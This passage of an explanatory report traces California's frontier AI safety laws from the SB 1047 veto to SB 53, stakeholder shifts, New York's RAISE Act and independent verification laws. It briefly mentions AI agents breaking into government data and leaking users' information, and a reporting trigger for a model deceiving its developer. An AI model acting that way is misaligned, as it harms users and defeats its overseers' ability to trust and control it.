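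On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to study the threats generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office was already working with frontier AI companies on risks to the energy supply. Newsom told it to study water next, then communications.

The federal institute and the emergency office could study dangers and issue advice, but none of this gave them the power to require a company to test its model or to stop a release. Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public", Roll Call (2024) reported.

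The federal side of this arrangement was also vulnerable to the coming presidential election. Mowshowitz pointed out that Donald Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Without the order, he wrote, the country would depend on companies' voluntary commitments for even minimal transparency about the most powerful models.

Newsom also asked three academics to help the state develop guardrails:

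- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who had published the best-known essay against SB 1047;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace;
- Jennifer Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley.

Li's appointment angered the bill's supporters, who noted that she had an AI start-up. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told Politico it was "ironic" to give the task to people who had been outspoken against the bill, and she doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI. She said that if leaders of start-ups and universities had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies, which had always had the biggest say. Her reply did not address Olle's complaint that she had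 already taken a side.

Kousser could understand why a governor would turn to experts. He said many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, and with so many voices warning of danger, a veto may have seemed safer. But experts disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had urged Newsom to sign it, while Li had opposed it. Newsom therefore had to decide which scientists to believe, and he chose Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to help lead the group. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the group's final report the following June.

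## Who changed position when a narrower bill came back in 2025?

In January 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. SB 53 gives officials much less room to judge whether a company's models are safe. That makes it a rough test of the claim that SB 1047's opponents mainly distrusted regulators. If the claim is right, some of them should have accepted SB 53 even if they thought AI no more dangerous than before.

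SB 53 also cost less to comply with, so a company that had objected only to the cost of SB 1047 could have accepted it too. We can therefore learn more about whom opponents trusted to govern frontier AI from those who also opposed SB 53 than from those who dropped their opposition.

### What Newsom's experts recommended

Wiener said he had written SB 53 to match the findings of the working group that Newsom set up after the veto, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The group, led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, published its final report on 17 June 2025. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers.

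Li's appointment had angered SB 1047's supporters, but people from both sides contributed. Joseph Gonzalez, who had signed the researchers' letter asking for a veto, was a senior adviser. Ion Stoica, the letter's first signatory, reviewed the March draft, as did Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They started from what an international group of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late. They recommended measures that would produce evidence. They also counted more than observed harm as evidence, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

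AI companies hold much of the evidence. The report compared AI with tobacco and energy, industries whose companies knew more about the dangers of their products than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. Their case for disclosure rested partly on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they reveal. The average score was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for the steps taken to reduce them and 15 percent for what happened once people used the models.

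Disclosure alone would leave the public relying on companies' accounts of themselves, so the group also wanted outsiders to test the models. Independent testers are more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff, and have no commercial tie to it. But many companies' terms of service let them ban or sue people who probe their models for safety problems, so the group recommended legal protection for such research. It called the whole approach "trust but verify". Independent researchers, journalists and whistleblowers would have done much of the checking, leaving less for a state agency to judge.

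### SB 53 and SB 1047 compared

The comparison below uses the final text of each bill. The details of SB 53 come from the enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations at any cost; most duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
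| Changes to thresholds | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Liability | Reasonable care; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No new duty of care or limit on release; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
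| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop models it controls | No requirement |
| New agency | Board of Frontier Models | None; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
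| Computing customers | Operators of large clusters must check them | No requirement |
| CalCompute | Consortium of 14 plans it, if funded | The same |

SB 53 kept the computing threshold, although Newsom had complained in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored small, specialised models. A developer that spends $5 million on a biology model has no duties under either bill. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

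SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect. It covers the model from the earlier example that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost $88 million, which SB 1047 would not have covered. A start-up that trained this model would have to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. The company would need a safety framework only if its revenue passed $500 million.

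Bommasani and colleagues accepted computing power as an imperfect stand-in for danger. They were more doubtful about thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential models. So the revenue test went against the advice of the group whose findings Wiener was following.

SB 53 also brought back some enforcement before harm occurs, by letting the Attorney General seek civil penalties from a company that ignores its own safety framework. The penalties are small, though. For the $160 million model in the earlier example, the maximum for a first violation falls from $16 million under SB 1047 to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

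The Attorney General has less to interpret, however. He has to show that a company failed to publish its framework, failed to report an incident, broke its own rules or misled the public, rather than persuade a court that a model posed an "unreasonable risk", the phrase that worried Ball and other critics.

The reporting rule is much narrower than SB 1047's. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer must tell the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft itself.

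The sponsors' letter, reproduced in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), credited the bill with carrying out the working group's advice on safety disclosures, testing results, incident reports and whistleblowers. That is fair but incomplete, because the final text has neither independent audits nor legal protection for outside researchers. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and other provisions in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

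### Who moved

| 2024 participant | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 by September 2025 | Moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Newsom | Vetoed it | Signed it | Yes |
| Anthropic | Opposed the July draft; cautiously approved the final text | Supported it | Yes, further towards support |
| OpenAI, Meta, Google | Opposed | On neither side of the committee's register | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | On neither side of the register | Unclear |
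| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Slightly |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | No |
| Encode, Economic Security California Action | Co-sponsors | Co-sponsors | No |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsor | Not listed; Secure AI Project was the third co-sponsor | Unclear |
| District Council of Iron Workers | Supported | Supported | No |
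| SAG-AFTRA | Supported | Not listed | Unclear |
| California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California | Not on the April 2024 list | Supported | New to the list |
| Transparency Coalition | Thought the final text too weak | Supported | Yes |

The blank entries for OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz do not show that they had dropped their objections. None of the three developers had registered a position on SB 1047 by April 2024 either, but all three publicly opposed it that summer. Companies can also leave lobbying to trade associations.

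Anthropic endorsed the change in approach most clearly, writing that SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This overstates the difference, since SB 1047 also let developers write their own safety protocols. But SB 1047 did include a shutdown requirement and a limit on releases, which SB 53 lacks.

SB 53 also includes most of the changes that Anthropic requested and Wiener rejected in 2024. It allows 15 days for reporting incidents, drops the checks on computing customers and has no catch-all category of harm. It only partly meets the company's fourth request, for narrower whistleblower protection, because it still protects employees who report a serious danger that breaks no rule.

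In supporting the bill, Anthropic also told legislators that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Its view of private companies had hardly changed since 2024, when it said they lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk, but the narrower bill changed how much it would have to rely on officials.

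The trust explanation fits the trade associations less well. The committee's register for SB 53 lists nine opponents, as many as SB 1047 had in April 2024. Five opposed the bill outright, and four opposed it unless it was amended. The list of supporters grew from 41 to more than 50, partly because child-safety and parents' groups joined.

Legislators also made cuts in 2025 that should have mattered to anyone worried about official discretion. In August, Encode (2025) and its allies wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee to support the July text. In early September, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing the audits and the Attorney General's power to change who was covered. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Encode remained a sponsor, and the main opponents kept the positions recorded in a California Assembly analysis before the cuts.

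Some groups may not have had time to update their positions, as the committee itself warned. But the California Chamber of Commerce and its two co-signers had read the September text, because their letter discussed it. They welcomed the improvements and listed what was still wrong:

- The bill regulated large companies and let risky models from small ones escape.
- It did not say clearly that a developer had no responsibility for models that others had substantially modified.
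- The Office of Emergency Services might fail to protect confidential reports from hackers and foreign adversaries.
- Whistleblower rules for a single industry would cause confusion.
- A company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, with no period in which to correct it.

Only the complaint about the Office of Emergency Services is plainly about trust in a state body, and it concerns the office's ability to keep secrets. The complaint about fines is partly about how officials would use their powers, but it treats the maximum fine as the usual one, while the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The groups said their first objection was consistent with their position on SB 1047, and they supported it with the working group's warning about company-size thresholds. Taken at face value, they were asking for a law that would cover more companies, which people who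 fear regulators would be unlikely to want.

The Chamber of Progress came closer to the old argument when it objected that "catastrophic risk" was so vague that regulators and whistleblowers could interpret it as they liked. But it also called many of the scenarios speculative or unrealistic, an objection about the risk itself. Its letter also criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the final text does not contain.

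The Transparency Coalition complained in 2024 that lobbying had weakened SB 1047 too far, yet a year later it supported SB 53, a weaker law. Distrust of the state cannot explain this change. SB 53 is mostly about transparency, the group's main cause, and the veto of SB 1047 may also have persuaded the group that a modest law was the best it could get.

Votes in the legislature changed less than the bill did. The Senate passed an early draft of SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before the working group had finished its report. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the Senate's final vote on 13 September as 29–8, almost the same as the 30–9 for SB 1047. In both years, opposition in the Senate appeared between spring and the end of the session, even though each bill had become weaker in the areas that opponents complained about. The Senate Rules Committee recorded the Assembly vote as 45–7,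 compared with 48–16 in 2024. The committee did not yet have a roll call, and early Assembly counts can change, but fewer members seem to have been willing to vote no.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

New York's legislature also passed an AI safety bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and lower the maximum penalty to $3 million. The agreed version uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must fund the office. The law takes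 effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that frontier safety was a job for the federal government, so it changed position by supporting a state law with a permanent supervisory office. This suggests that state offices had not been its main objection. California and New York both gave up the power to decide afterwards that a company should not have released a model, and OpenAI may have cared more about that power. But a release ban was the provision that could have cost OpenAI the most, so business interest explains the change just as well as distrust of officials does.

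In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which included the audit requirement that California had dropped. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law requires large frontier developers to have independent professionals audit their assessments of catastrophic risk every year from 2028.

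On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the Government Operations Agency recognise independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory, but SB 813 does not oblige any developer to hire a verifier, and California has no general requirement to use one.

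These laws shift the question from whether to trust officials to whether to trust auditors. Kalkar and colleagues warned that companies still control most outside evaluations, because they decide who gets access, often pay for the work and can restrict what evaluators publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Kalkar and colleagues reported that disputes about publishing the results had already begun.

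The public seems to like the idea of independent experts. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Fathom in which 56 percent of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop safeguards for AI. In the same survey, 67 percent viewed independent verification organisations favourably and 70 percent thought them an important first step. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent wanted mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development.

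Fathom helped define the model that its survey asked about, and Kalkar and colleagues belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so both had a stake in the results. The word "independent" may also have attracted support. None of these figures show whether people would trust a verifier chosen by the state or one paid by a developer.

On the day Newsom signed the California laws, OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety regulation, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI already preferred federal action, but the federal measures listed in its 2024 letter against SB 1047 included voluntary commitments, so its call for binding rules went further than the letter.

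The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an independent assessment every six months, whereas SB 1047 would have required an annual audit.

### What else had changed

Comparing people's positions on the two bills works best if only the bill changed, but much else changed after September 2024. Models became more capable, so people's risk estimates probably changed too. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of danger had grown even in the three months between their draft and final reports, citing a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

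Newsom had asked for evidence in his veto message, and his own experts told him that it was growing. He may have signed the 2025 bill because he thought the risk was higher, because the bill was milder, or both. A higher estimate of the risk explains Anthropic's position less convincingly, because the company already thought the danger was near in 2024. The business associations could read the same findings and still opposed the bill.

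The security incidents of 2026 came too late to affect SB 53 or the signing of the RAISE Act. Kalkar and colleagues describe AI agents that broke into government data, swarmed into outside software repositories and leaked users' information, and they say these breaches prompted calls for better testing. The incidents may help explain the interest in verifiers and OpenAI's request for national rules. SB 53 might not have brought such events to the state's attention, because it requires a developer to report a break-in only if someone was hurt, damage passed $1 billion, or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

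On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states. Companies that expected a court or Congress to override state laws had less reason to fight each one. Others may have wanted Congress to use the state laws as a model. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that California's and New York's laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

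SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. That answers part of OpenAI's 2024 complaint about states duplicating federal work, but it doesn't change how much anyone has to trust California officials.

Elections make companies' public positions harder to interpret. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act. A month later OpenAI expressed support for the version that Hochul signed. The bill had become milder in the meantime, and Brockman's politics are not the company's, but a judgment about whether OpenAI changed its position should take into account the campaign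 against Bores as well as the company's statement.
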